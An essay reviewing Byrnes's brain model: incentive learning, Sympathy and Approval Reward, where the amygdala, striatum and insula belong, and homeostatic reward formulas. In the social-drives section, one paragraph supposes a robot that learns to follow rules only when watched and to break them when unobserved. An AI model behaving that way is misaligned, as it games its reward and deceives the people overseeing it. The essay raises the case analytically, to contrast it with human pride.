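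On Byrnes's account, the brains of the first group had everything needed for the right choice, but in separate places. The cortex could predict that the lever would lead to sugar water, and innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem made drinking good for a thirsty animal. But no Assessor signaled to the Steering Subsystem that a drink was coming, so the Steering Subsystem didn't override the old valence.

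Byrnes thinks the prediction occurred in the salt experiment but not here mainly because of timing. The salt arrived in the rat's mouth the moment the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of specific bodily events, such as tasting salt, fade quickly when an outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away, while predictions of valence extend much further.

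The flap provides evidence for this. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever for food but didn't open the flap to get it. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed the lever slowly but often opened the flap. The smell of food at the flap might explain this result, but a later experiment confirmed that rats need incentive learning less for outcomes that are almost immediate.

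Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and went to the market to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit, and when he tried some he gagged. He had gone to the market because of his learned valence for watermelon, and only the sight of the fruit triggered the prediction of sickness.

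In January 2026 Byrnes added that this account was too simple, at least for people. After he gagged, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach churn at the idea of watermelon, so some bodily predictions must extend more than a few seconds ahead. A nauseated person can also find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week. Yet many people would order it anyway, because its learned valence is high enough or because they like to think of themselves as sensible planners.

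Other results fit the model only with extra assumptions. Rats prefer the right lever immediately if the sugar water is very dilute, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have often drunk when thirsty. In another study, rats pressed a lever more as soon as they were short of salt, even though they had to walk to a dispenser to drink. But they pressed it just as much if it had given them plain water and the salt water had come without a press. Byrnes suggests that the cage as a whole made them expect salt, and that they pressed the lever because they were excited and it was the obvious thing to do.

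Byrnes's account can fit almost any of these results because it allows for two kinds of prediction, different fading rates and unknown past experience, and he ranks such experiments low as a way to learn about the brain. But researchers could test his account by repeating the salt experiment with a gap of several seconds between the lever and the salt. It predicts that the lever would become much less attractive to rats that crave salt, or not attractive at all.

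### Sympathy and approval

Taste buds connect to the brainstem, so the Steering Subsystem can easily detect a good cake. But no sense organ detects that a friend is happy or that a colleague has lost respect for someone. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though the Steering Subsystem doesn't represent scientists or admiration.

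Laughter may show how a simple social reaction comes to depend on learned concepts. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits trigger laughter when a basically safe situation has mild signs of danger, as when someone tickles a baby. An Assessor learns to predict the reaction from increasingly abstract situations, until the person laughs at jokes. Marblestone says that researchers have found the relevant circuits in rats by tickling them. This gives the theory some support, but we can't learn from rats whether the same circuit explains jokes.

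Sympathy is harder to explain, because it depends on what someone else feels. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, voices and touch. These detectors switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that roughly means another person is present. An Assessor learns to predict this signal, so the signal also comes on when someone merely thinks of a friend. The isolated mice that used touch to tell whether they had company may have a detector of this kind. The monkeys raised without seeing faces showed no preference for looking at them, which is less encouraging for the idea of an innate face detector.

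Next, the Steering Subsystem has to distinguish another person's feelings from one's own. Byrnes thinks that people understand a friend's joy partly by briefly simulating it, using some of the same learned concepts that represent their own feelings. He proposes that the signal for another person briefly turns attention away from one's own body. Any feeling that the Assessors detect in that moment therefore probably belongs to the other person, and innate circuits can respond to it accordingly. They might produce compassion by issuing a positive valence when a friend feels good, or spite by issuing a negative one when an enemy does.

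The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. If Ahmed turns to someone and makes eye contact, he is probably thinking about that person, so any pleasure he shows is probably about them. If the circuit in that person's brain rewards them when he shows pleasure at such moments, it in effect rewards them for being liked by him. In two essays from 2025, *Social drives 1* and *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes calls the two effects Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

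He thinks Approval Reward also operates when a person only imagines what others would think, and that this explains many long-term plans. Someone who saves for three months to buy a car gives up things they would enjoy, but they also feel proud of saving, and may tell friends about it or imagine telling them. Saving is therefore rewarding long before they have the car.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot is seen following a rule. He expects that the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and would break them when nobody is looking. Approval Reward instead responds to the person's own thoughts, including thoughts about imagined observers, so it can make people proud of good behaviour that nobody sees.

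Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the Assessors, fairly confident about the use of attention to read other people's feelings, and much less confident about the particular circuits for compassion and approval, which he calls "oversimplified at best". The cell groups central to his proposal are hypothetical. The current version, a preprint from May 2026 also titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is still subtitled "a sketch". His claim that Approval Reward probably occurs thousands of times a day is a guess.

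A simpler possibility is that approval could acquire a positive valence through ordinary learning, as a familiar bakery's sign does, because the adults who approve of a child usually also feed and comfort the child. Pride in unseen good deeds is only weak evidence against this, because a learned value can last a long time without the original reward. Byrnes suggests looking for the special circuits by finding the brainstem neurons that detect other animals, tracing their connections, and studying each target in turn. A circuit for sympathy should affect how an animal responds to a companion's pain or pleasure, but not how it responds to its own.

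## Where the amygdala, ventral striatum and insula belong

Byrnes's account of motivation depends on learned circuits that predict innate reactions. He puts many of these circuits in regions that others regard as sources of emotion. The amygdala is commonly associated with fear, the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral, or lower, striatum) with pleasure and craving, and the insula with gut feelings. If these regions produce fears or wants that an animal never learned, Byrnes has drawn the boundary between the Learning and Steering Subsystems in the wrong place.

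Byrnes assigns regions mostly by embryonic origin. The anatomist Larry Swanson divides the telencephalon, the large front part of the brain, into cortex, striatum and pallidum. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes puts all of the cortex and striatum on the learning side. That includes the insula, which is cortex, and the nucleus accumbens, which is striatum because it grows from the same embryonic structure as the rest of the striatum and contains the same characteristic cells. Byrnes takes these similarities as a hint that the whole striatum runs one kind of learning algorithm, but he knows of no literature that tests the idea.

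The amygdala is harder to place because it isn't really one thing. Byrnes calls it a "heterogeneous mish-mosh" of unrelated neurons that early anatomists lumped together because they were close to each other. Four parts matter here:

- The basolateral amygdala is cortex-like and exchanges signals with the cortex, thalamus and ventral striatum.
- The cortical amygdala is also cortex-like and receives signals about smell.
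- The central amygdala is striatum-like and exchanges signals with the hypothalamus and brainstem.
- The medial amygdala is striatum-like and passes signals about smell to the hypothalamus.

### Fear with and without an amygdala

Byrnes thinks much of the amygdala consists of Thought Assessors, such as one that learns when to release digestive enzymes. Many animal experiments fit this view. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* (Gruber and McDonald, 2012) describes rabbits that heard a tone before each shock near the eye and saw a light unrelated to the shocks. After a few repetitions, their heart rates fell at the tone but hardly changed at the light. Damage to the central or basolateral amygdala impairs this learning.

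Damage to the central amygdala can leave unlearned reactions intact. Rats rear up at an unfamiliar light, lose interest if nothing follows, and keep rearing if the light comes to signal food. Rats with this damage rear up normally at first, but don't keep rearing when the light signals food.

Something similar happens in people. A woman known as SM has a rare disease that damaged most of her amygdala on both sides when she was an adolescent. Snakes, horror films and a robber with a knife didn't frighten her. Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other women with the same kind of damage to take one deep breath of a gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), all three women panicked, gasped for air and tried to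 rip off their masks. Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked.

The women had shown no fear beforehand, whereas many of the healthy participants began to sweat just before the gas arrived. In Byrnes's model, the fear the women lacked would be a learned prediction that something bad is coming, and their panic would be an innate reaction of the Steering Subsystem. The researchers name the brainstem and the region that includes the hypothalamus as possible sources of the panic, but they also name the insula. The experiment therefore supports Byrnes's view of the amygdala better than his view of panic.

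In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) retested two of the women, who are identical twins, this time by injecting a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound. Both twins became anxious and one panicked, as did four of 15 healthy women. The twin who didn't panic felt no breathlessness, though every healthy participant did. Neither twin noticed a change in her heartbeat or breathing at low doses that most healthy people could feel. The amygdala may therefore help people sense the state of their bodies, as well as predict what will happen to them.

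These cases show that people can panic without an amygdala, but an intact amygdala might still produce some innate fear. John Wemmie, the senior researcher on the first study, had expected the women to stay calm because he had earlier found that a mouse's amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear. The review *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* places these detectors in the basolateral amygdala and estimates that they are about ten times less sensitive than the main detector in the brainstem. If these detectors can frighten a mouse without any prior experience, then one of the parts of the amygdala that Byrnes is most confident about contains an innate alarm. He could reply that the gas is just another input to a learning circuit, and that any mouse has had chances to learn what stale air leads to.

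### Innate reactions to smell

Smell is harder for Byrnes's model to explain, as he admits. Mice avoid the smell of a predator they have never met, so the model needs information about that smell to get from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through a region that learns from scratch, which would scramble it.

Root and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour*, found that the information takes a route that Byrnes's model rules out, from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, to the cortical amygdala. Mice need this route for both innate attraction and innate avoidance. *The smell of fear*, a review of research on one predator odour, reports that mice avoided the odour less and froze less when researchers silenced this connection. Activating neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala made mice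 behave much as they do when they smell the predator.

A later study from Root's laboratory, *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, examined how a piece of cortex could do this. Howe, Chan and colleagues recorded from 345 neurons in 13 mice while the mice smelled two attractive, two neutral and two repellent odours. The combined activity of the neurons identified the odour but not whether it was good or bad. A computer program that classified the odours from this activity confused good odours with bad ones about as often as it confused the two good ones with each other.

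Whether a smell attracts or repels seems to depend on where the neurons send their signals. Neurons at the front of the region connect mostly to the medial amygdala, and stimulating them makes mice stay away. Neurons at the back connect mostly to the nucleus accumbens, and stimulating them attracts mice. The front and back also contain different types of cell, so genes could wire them differently. But the repellent odours did not activate a larger share of neurons at the front than at the back. Howe and colleagues think that the pattern across many neurons matters, but they don't explain how it sends the signal for a bad smell to the medial amygdala.

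This comes closer to refuting Byrnes than any of the evidence about faces or newborns. The behaviour is useful and needs no experience, a piece of cortex carries the specific information, and the behaviour is lost when researchers silence the connection. But this piece of cortex is unusual. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* explains that signals from the olfactory bulb arrive there in an orderly arrangement, whereas other smell cortex mixes them up. The orderly arrangement provides the predictable wiring that genes need to specify a reaction, so an innate reaction is more likely here than in most of the cortex.

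In a 2023 post, *I’m confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, Byrnes gave 60% odds that he would move the medial amygdala to the Steering Subsystem if he studied it more closely. A good reason to move it is that, according to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, it relays smell signals to three connected cell groups in the hypothalamus that respond to predators but not to pain or to threats from other members of the species. He also gave 50% odds that a direct connection runs from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus or brainstem. One tracing study in rats had reported such a connection, and he later found a second report.

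Neither change would solve the problem that Root's experiments raise. Moving the medial amygdala leaves the cortical amygdala on the learning side, and the predator's smell passes through the cortical amygdala first. A direct connection may well exist, but it can't be enough by itself if mice avoid the smell less when researchers silence the route through the cortical amygdala.

Byrnes has also suggested that striatum-like regions might start out as relays that pass each input to a matching output until learning changes the connections. Such a relay could help a mouse flee from a predator the first time it meets one. But a region that began as a useful relay would not be learning from scratch, however much it learned later.

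### Hunting and the central amygdala

Researchers can make mice hunt by stimulating the central amygdala. The review *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes mice that attacked both insects and artificial prey during stimulation. The central amygdala controls different parts of the hunt through different connections to the brainstem. *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* reports that stimulating its fibres to the periaqueductal grey, in the upper brainstem, made mice start hunting sooner and chase faster. Stimulating its fibres to a lower part of the brainstem made them chew and tense their neck muscles.

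*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* notes that stimulating the pathway from the amygdala to the periaqueductal grey produced hunting only when prey, or something like it, was present. The stimulation therefore seems to strengthen the mouse's response to what it sees, which does not establish that the hunting instinct is in the amygdala. The order of the actions may come from the brainstem, since *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior* reports that neurons in the periaqueductal grey encode the sequence.

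Byrnes can reply, as he can for emotions evoked from the amygdala, that stimulation mimics a Thought Assessor's learned prediction (here, that it is time to hunt) and the brainstem responds. A better experiment would be to silence the central amygdala in mice that had never met an insect. If they hunted their first cricket as well as other mice do, the amygdala's contribution would probably be learned. If they ignored the cricket, Byrnes would have to explain how the Assessor had been trained.

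### The nucleus accumbens and pleasure

Gruber and McDonald describe the ventral striatum and amygdala as parts of a network for emotional memory. The network learns quickly which sights and sounds have led to good or bad outcomes, and forgets slowly. It makes an animal approach, avoid or ignore something, and it strengthens or suppresses actions that other parts of the striatum select. This is close to what Byrnes expects from a learned prediction of valence.

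The accumbens is associated with pleasure, and activity rose most there when Robinson and Berridge's salt-craving rats saw the salt lever. This might suggest a more innate role, but rats don't need the accumbens to react to tastes. Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, note that animals still show attraction to sweet things and aversion to bitter ones after surgeons disconnect the upper brain, apparently because brainstem circuits control these reactions. If stimulating the accumbens made a rat lick its lips more at sugar, that would show that the accumbens can strengthen an innate reaction, but a learned prediction of sweetness could do the same. To tell the difference, researchers would need rats that had never tasted anything sweet, which is difficult because milk contains sugar.

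The smell experiments are better evidence that the accumbens has an innate function. Howe and colleagues found that mice need the cortical amygdala neurons that connect to the accumbens for their innate attraction to odours. So the accumbens may help attract a mouse to a smell before the mouse has learned what the smell means. But those neurons could also branch to other brain regions, and the attraction might depend on those branches.

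### The insula and taste

Byrnes thinks the brainstem produces the innate reactions to taste, while the insula has to learn what tastes mean. If he is right, the insula should not be necessary for basic feelings.

Studies of brain damage fit this expectation. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio proposes that feelings arise first below the cortex, in parts of the brainstem that receive signals from the body, and that the cortex then repeats them and relates them to decisions and imagination. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) describe a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain despite severe damage to the insula, the amygdala and the front of the cingulate cortex. But much of the cortex can survive such damage, and the feelings might depend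 on what survives.

Peng and colleagues' own experiment is harder for Byrnes to explain. In mice, sweet and bitter tastes activate separate patches of the insula, about two millimetres apart. The researchers used optogenetics to activate one patch or the other with light. Mice came to prefer a chamber where the sweet patch was activated and to avoid one where the bitter patch was. Thirsty mice licked much less water when the bitter patch was active. When the light stimulating that patch was strong, some of them gagged and tried to clean their mouths, although they had tasted only water. Mice that weren't very thirsty licked plain water eagerly if each lick activated the sweet patch.

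These mice could have learned earlier in life what sweet and bitter tastes lead to, so the researchers repeated the licking tests in mice that couldn't taste either one because they lacked a necessary gene. The light had the same effects, and the researchers conclude that the reactions are innate.

The review *The Insula and Taste Learning* raises some doubts. The light may also have activated neighbouring areas that register how pleasant something is or help to control the internal organs. Mice without the taste gene can still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water, probably because of what sugar does after they swallow it, so they have some experience of sugar as a reward. But it is hard to see how that experience could have trained a sweet patch that no sweet taste had ever activated, and it doesn't explain the bitter patch.

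The patches' connections offer a simpler explanation. According to *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*, the sweet patch connects to the basolateral amygdala and the bitter patch to the central amygdala. Activating the first makes mice lick more, and activating the second makes them lick less. Byrnes allows for innate large-scale wiring in the cortex. But if innate wiring also carries each taste to the right patch, a mouse can reject a bitter taste through its cortex before it has learned anything. The insula would then have useful output from the start, which his hypothesis does not allow.

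Peng and colleagues silenced the patches only in mice trained to report a taste by licking or not licking. With the bitter patch silent, the mice could no longer reliably identify bitter tastes but still recognised sweet ones. The experiment didn't test whether a mouse needs the insula to reject the first bitter thing it tastes. The brainstem alone can trigger this rejection, so the insula may only duplicate an innate reaction. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against Byrnes than the smell experiments, in which silencing the connection to the cortical amygdala did reduce an innate reaction.

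### The pallidum changes sides

In 2024, Byrnes removed the pallidum from the Learning Subsystem, but he was sure only about the parts that extend the brainstem's arousal system. He says other parts could go in either subsystem, depending on where one decides a learning algorithm ends and its output begins.

Chen and Macosko put the whole pallidum in the Steering Subsystem because mouse atlases show that it has a wide variety of cell types. Their learning regions include the striatum (including the nucleus accumbens), the olfactory cortex, and the cortical subplate, a group of structures beneath the cortex. They don't assign the amygdala by name, but mouse atlases usually count the basolateral amygdala as part of the subplate, and the cortical amygdala belongs to the olfactory cortex, so both would be on the learning side.

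Their method may therefore miss the innate circuit that Howe and colleagues studied. That circuit has distinctive cell types at its front and back, as Chen and Macosko would expect of inherited wiring, but it is only a small part of the olfactory cortex, so a count for the whole region could easily hide it.

### A line or a zone

Few experiments have tested whether a region's first outputs are useful, so Byrnes usually has to rely on embryonic origin, which is an unreliable guide. He already accepts that the olfactory bulb, which is cortex by origin, may work more like the thalamus. The cortical amygdala now looks like another exception, and taste cortex may be one too.

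The border between the two subsystems is therefore better described as a zone, where regions that mostly learn also contain some innate circuits. The clearest examples of these circuits involve smell and taste, plausibly because both senses use receptors that respond to particular chemicals, some of which have signaled food or danger for a very long time. Learned concepts like debt have no receptors of their own, so these circuits don't undermine Byrnes's argument about them.

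Moving the medial amygdala to the Steering Subsystem would change very little, because it would only add another relay for smell. Moving the cortical amygdala or the taste patches would mean that nearly all of the cortex learns from scratch, rather than all of it, and Byrnes already expects minor exceptions. The nucleus accumbens matters more. If it turned out to determine innately which things are good, some of the brain's reward function would be in the striatum, and Byrnes could no longer say that all human desires come from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He could still distinguish innate reward from learned value, but he would have to look for both in the same small region.

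## One objective or many competing drives?

Different neurons make a mouse hungry, thirsty or eager for company, and researchers can switch on one kind without the others. Byrnes nevertheless writes of the brain's reward function in the singular. If the Steering Subsystem somehow adds these drives together, it contains an objective in roughly the sense that AlphaZero's scoring rule is one, but otherwise it may be only a collection of separate drives.

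There are three possibilities. The Steering Subsystem might issue a reward that scores only one thing, as AlphaZero's rule scores only the result of the game. It might measure several needs separately and combine them into one reward number (a scalar) using a fixed rule. Or it might consist of separate controllers, each with its own reward or built-in behaviour, that interact only by competing over what the animal does next.

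A single reward, such as one for survival or reproduction, is the least plausible option. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that such a reward would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead supplied many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth and play. The serious disagreement is over whether the brain combines these rewards into one or has separate controllers that compete.

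Byrnes's model is mostly of the combined kind, because valence is a common measure applied to every thought. Chen and Macosko likewise describe the Steering Subsystem as containing many drives and arbitrating among them. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, are closer to the idea of competing controllers. They describe the hypothalamus as a set of separate circuits, each with a hard-wired way of pursuing one goal, such as feeding, drinking or mating. They add that the striatum can be seen as a "parliament" that decides between goals. Since Byrnes counts the striatum as part of the Learning Subsystem, their view would mean that learned circuits help settle conflicts between innate drives.

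### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out a combined reward mathematically. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature, water and glucose close to their ideal levels, or set points. Keramati and Gutkin define drive as the body's overall distance from its set points:

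D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the state of the body, h₁ and h₂ are the current levels of two of its quantities, and h₁* and h₂* are their set points. The numbers n and m determine how the separate deficits combine. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. (Keramati and Gutkin use that name for n = m = 1, but those settings just add up the deficits.) If an animal has a hunger deficit of 4 and a thirst deficit of 3, its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The table shows the animal's reward for removing 2 units of either deficit, first from this starting point and then after it has eaten once.

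| Hunger and thirst before | Action | Hunger and thirst after | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | Eat | 2 and 3 | 5 to 3.61 | 1.39 |
| 4 and 3 | Drink | 4 and 1 | 5 to 4.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 and 3 | Eat | 0 and 3 | 3.61 to 3 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 3 | Drink | 2 and 1 | 3.61 to 2.24 | 1.37 |

The animal should eat first and then drink, and it needs no separate instruction to switch. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. If the animal had started with no thirst, the first meal would have reduced its drive from 4 to 2 and earned a reward of 2 instead of 1.39. Keramati and Gutkin mention similar effects in real animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and a calcium shortage reducing the appetite for phosphorus. If the formula only added up the deficits, removing 2 units of either would always earn 2, and no need would affect the reward for meeting another.

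One flaw of Euclidean distance is that, when hunger is an animal's only unmet need, a meal that removes 2 units of hunger earns a reward of 2 however hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the same meal earns 4² − 2² = 12 at a hunger of 4 but 2² − 0² = 4 at a hunger of 2.

They also prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable, provided that the animal discounts later rewards, i.e. counts them for less. In the Euclidean example, eating and drinking leave the animal with deficits of 2 and 1 in either order, so the total reward is 5 − 2.24 = 2.76. But if the second reward counts for only 90% of its size, eating first is worth 2.63 and drinking first 2.58, so the animal does better by relieving the larger deficit first. Without discounting, an animal could let itself starve without losing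 any reward overall, because recovering would earn back all the reward it had lost.

The theory can explain why animals act before they have a deficit. In one experiment, animals received an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal each day. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated animal that learned from Keramati and Gutkin's reward did the same.

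But the brain can't wait for digestion before it issues a reward. Keramati and Gutkin describe thirsty animals that learned to peck a key for water when the water arrived in the mouth, but not when a tube delivered it straight to the stomach. Yet how soon the animals stopped depended on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. They conclude that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on that estimate. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

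Kurth-Nelson and colleagues think that having many goals protects an animal from errors like this. Each goal is only a proxy for evolutionary success, and pursuing any one of them too hard does harm, as in addiction. That is a good reason to have several drives, but it doesn't require separate controllers. The homeostatic formula also balances needs, because eating brings less reward as hunger falls, but it can't protect an animal whose estimates are wrong.

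The formula is also hard to apply beyond the needs of the body. The isolated mice's need for company fits it fairly well, because that need builds up and can be satisfied. It is much less clear what the set point for curiosity would be, and the formula has no term for the cause a hunger striker serves by refusing food.

### Hunger against pain

In 2018 Alhadeff and colleagues studied a conflict between hunger and pain in mice. Hunger weakened the animals' responses to inflammatory pain, the lasting kind that follows an injury, but not to acute pain. Activity in the hunger neurons of the hypothalamus had the same effect. The researchers traced this effect to the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that receives pain signals. Activating only the hunger neurons that connect to this cluster blocked the response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or painkillers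 did.

Both ends of this connection are in the Steering Subsystem, so at least some conflicts between drives can be settled without a competition in the striatum. The homeostatic formula predicts part of the result. If pain is a deficit of 3, removing 2 units of it gives a reward of 2 to a well-fed animal but only 0.88 to one with a hunger of 4, so a hungry animal should do less to relieve its pain. But the formula would need a special rule to explain why hunger reduces one kind of pain and not the other. This difference is useful because a mouse can look for food on a sore paw but still has to pull its paw away from something hot.

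Later work from the same laboratory suggests that the parabrachial nucleus handles several such conflicts. The abstract of *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior* describes neurons there that become more active after an injury and less active when the animal has a competing survival need. According to Penn Today, these neurons combine information about hunger, thirst and fear, and fire steadily during lasting pain. They therefore work somewhat like a combining rule, but only for pain.

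Pain can also suppress hunger, through different neurons. Phua, Tan and colleagues activated parabrachial neurons that respond to pain and connect to the hypothalamus, and mice then ate less often and were less willing to work for food (*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, 2021). Pauli, Park and colleagues found another group of parabrachial neurons that reduces feeding and increases anxiety (*Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety*, 2026). Unpleasant stimuli activate these neurons, which the researchers suggest help mice avoid eating in risky places.

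These circuits look more like a collection of special arrangements between particular drives than like one formula. A fixed rule could still combine the drives into one reward, since the rule could be arbitrarily complicated, with a clause for each kind of pain. But if any set of interactions counts as a rule, we learn very little from the claim that a rule combines the drives. The claim is informative only if it means that the interactions produce one number that the animal uses for learning or choosing.

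### Mice that are hungry and thirsty at once

In the old philosophical puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty stands exactly halfway between food and water. It has no reason to choose one over the other, so it stays where it is and dies. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, built a version of this puzzle for mice. They kept the mice short of food and water and put two spouts within equally easy reach, one for liquid food and one for water. When a smell signalled that both were available, the mouse's first lick decided which one it got. A mouse could make hundreds of these choices before it was full.

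The mice chose the same thing many times in a row and then suddenly switched. Even when hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of these runs fitted a process with a roughly 6% chance of switching at each choice, which would make the average run about 16 choices long. If the mice had simply followed the Euclidean formula, they would soon have alternated, because each meal makes water relatively more rewarding and each drink does the same for food. If one need had strict priority, they would have satisfied it completely before turning to the other.

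Mice still chose water more often the thirstier they were relative to their hunger, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. This comparison may slightly understate the influence of needs, because Richman and colleagues estimated them from how much food and water the mouse went on to take before it was satisfied. A noisy estimate of a need predicts choices poorly even if the need itself is important. But noise can't easily explain the long runs, since better measurement of the needs wouldn't make the mice alternate.

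The researchers also used light to stimulate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were only hungry. Mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating, although the stimulation was the same. When they switched, they often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

In recordings from hundreds of neurons at once, about 20% were already firing in the second before the smell arrived in a way that predicted whether the mouse would choose food or water. The hypothalamus and midbrain held more of this information than the striatum and frontal cortex, and no single region appeared to control the switches. Richman and colleagues model this shared activity as a ball rolling on a landscape with a dip for food and a dip for water. Hunger and thirst deepen the dips, and random noise keeps the ball moving until it crosses from one to the other. The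 model correctly predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch the longer it had to wait between choices. In this model, an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty doesn't get stuck, because it already leans toward food or water before it is offered a choice.

This is evidence against the idea that the brain compares two rewards at each choice and takes the larger, but it isn't strong evidence against a combined reward. In the wild, food and water are usually some distance apart, so an animal that went back and forth after every mouthful would spend most of its day walking. When switching takes time or effort, long runs of eating or drinking can earn more total reward than alternating. The spouts in the experiment were close together, but the mice may have inherited or learned a habit that is useful when food and water are farther apart. The random switches are harder to explain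 as a way of earning more reward, although they would reduce it very little when the two needs are nearly equal.

### Several learners in one agent

If drives compete as separate controllers, the brain may need to train them with separate signals. Dopamine neurons in fruit flies show that a brain can do this, and those in songbirds show that the signals needn't concern bodily needs. Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that different areas of the Learning Subsystem might learn from different steering signals. But Byrnes's model also has many training signals, only one of which is valence. The drives would be competing controllers only if several of these signals guided choices independently.

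Computer simulations can at least show whether such an arrangement would work. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, put an artificial agent in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had four internal levels that fell steadily, and it had to keep each one near a set point of 5 by moving to the right resource. One version of the agent had a single learner, whose reward was calculated by applying Keramati and Gutkin's formula to all four needs. The other had four learners. Each received the same input as the single learner, but its reward depended on only one need. Every learner estimated the future reward from each possible move (its Q-value), and this version of the agent chose the move whose four estimates had the highest sum. Both versions had about 1.09 million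 adjustable parameters.

The single learner did well only if it started with a long period of random moves to find out what was where. The agent with four learners did as well or better with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one learner controls the agent's movement, the other three end up in places they would not have chosen, and so they explore as a by-product.

Halfway through another test, the researchers held one internal level at 20, far above its set point, regardless of what the agent did. The agent with four learners kept its other three levels steady. In the agent with one learner, the other levels were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

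This second result may be due to the formula more than to the number of learners. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2. With these values, correcting a level that is off by 1 earns √(1⁴) − 0 = 1 when all other needs are at their set points, but only √(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002, when another need is stuck 15 units from its set point. The same rule that makes thirst reduce the reward for food has removed almost all the reward for correcting any other need. A combined reward that added up the fourth powers of the deficits would not have this problem, so the test doesn't show that separate learners are better than every combined reward.

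*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the later journal article on this work, reports similar advantages in various environments and finds that separate learners also cope well as the number of needs grows. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the learners as competing when the agent selects an action. These simulations suggest a possible reason for competing controllers to evolve, but they don't show whether this happened.

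### When preferences amount to one reward

Computer scientists have a more general version of this question. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that one reward function can express the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

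- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B is between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event t before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

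When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with the event t and continues with h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for that event alone and γ(t) is the discount.

Hunger and thirst seem to break the last condition. Multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove it, but can't reverse it. Yet in the worked example, the animal did better to eat than to drink, and starting both options with the same meal reversed that preference.

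The problem disappears if the animal's observations include the state of its body. "A meal at hunger 4" and "a meal at hunger 2" are then different events, and each can have its own fixed reward. The Steering Subsystem has this information, and the cortex doesn't need all of it. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the reward comes from an outside designer who observes things the learning agent doesn't, and in Byrnes's model the Steering Subsystem is much like that designer.

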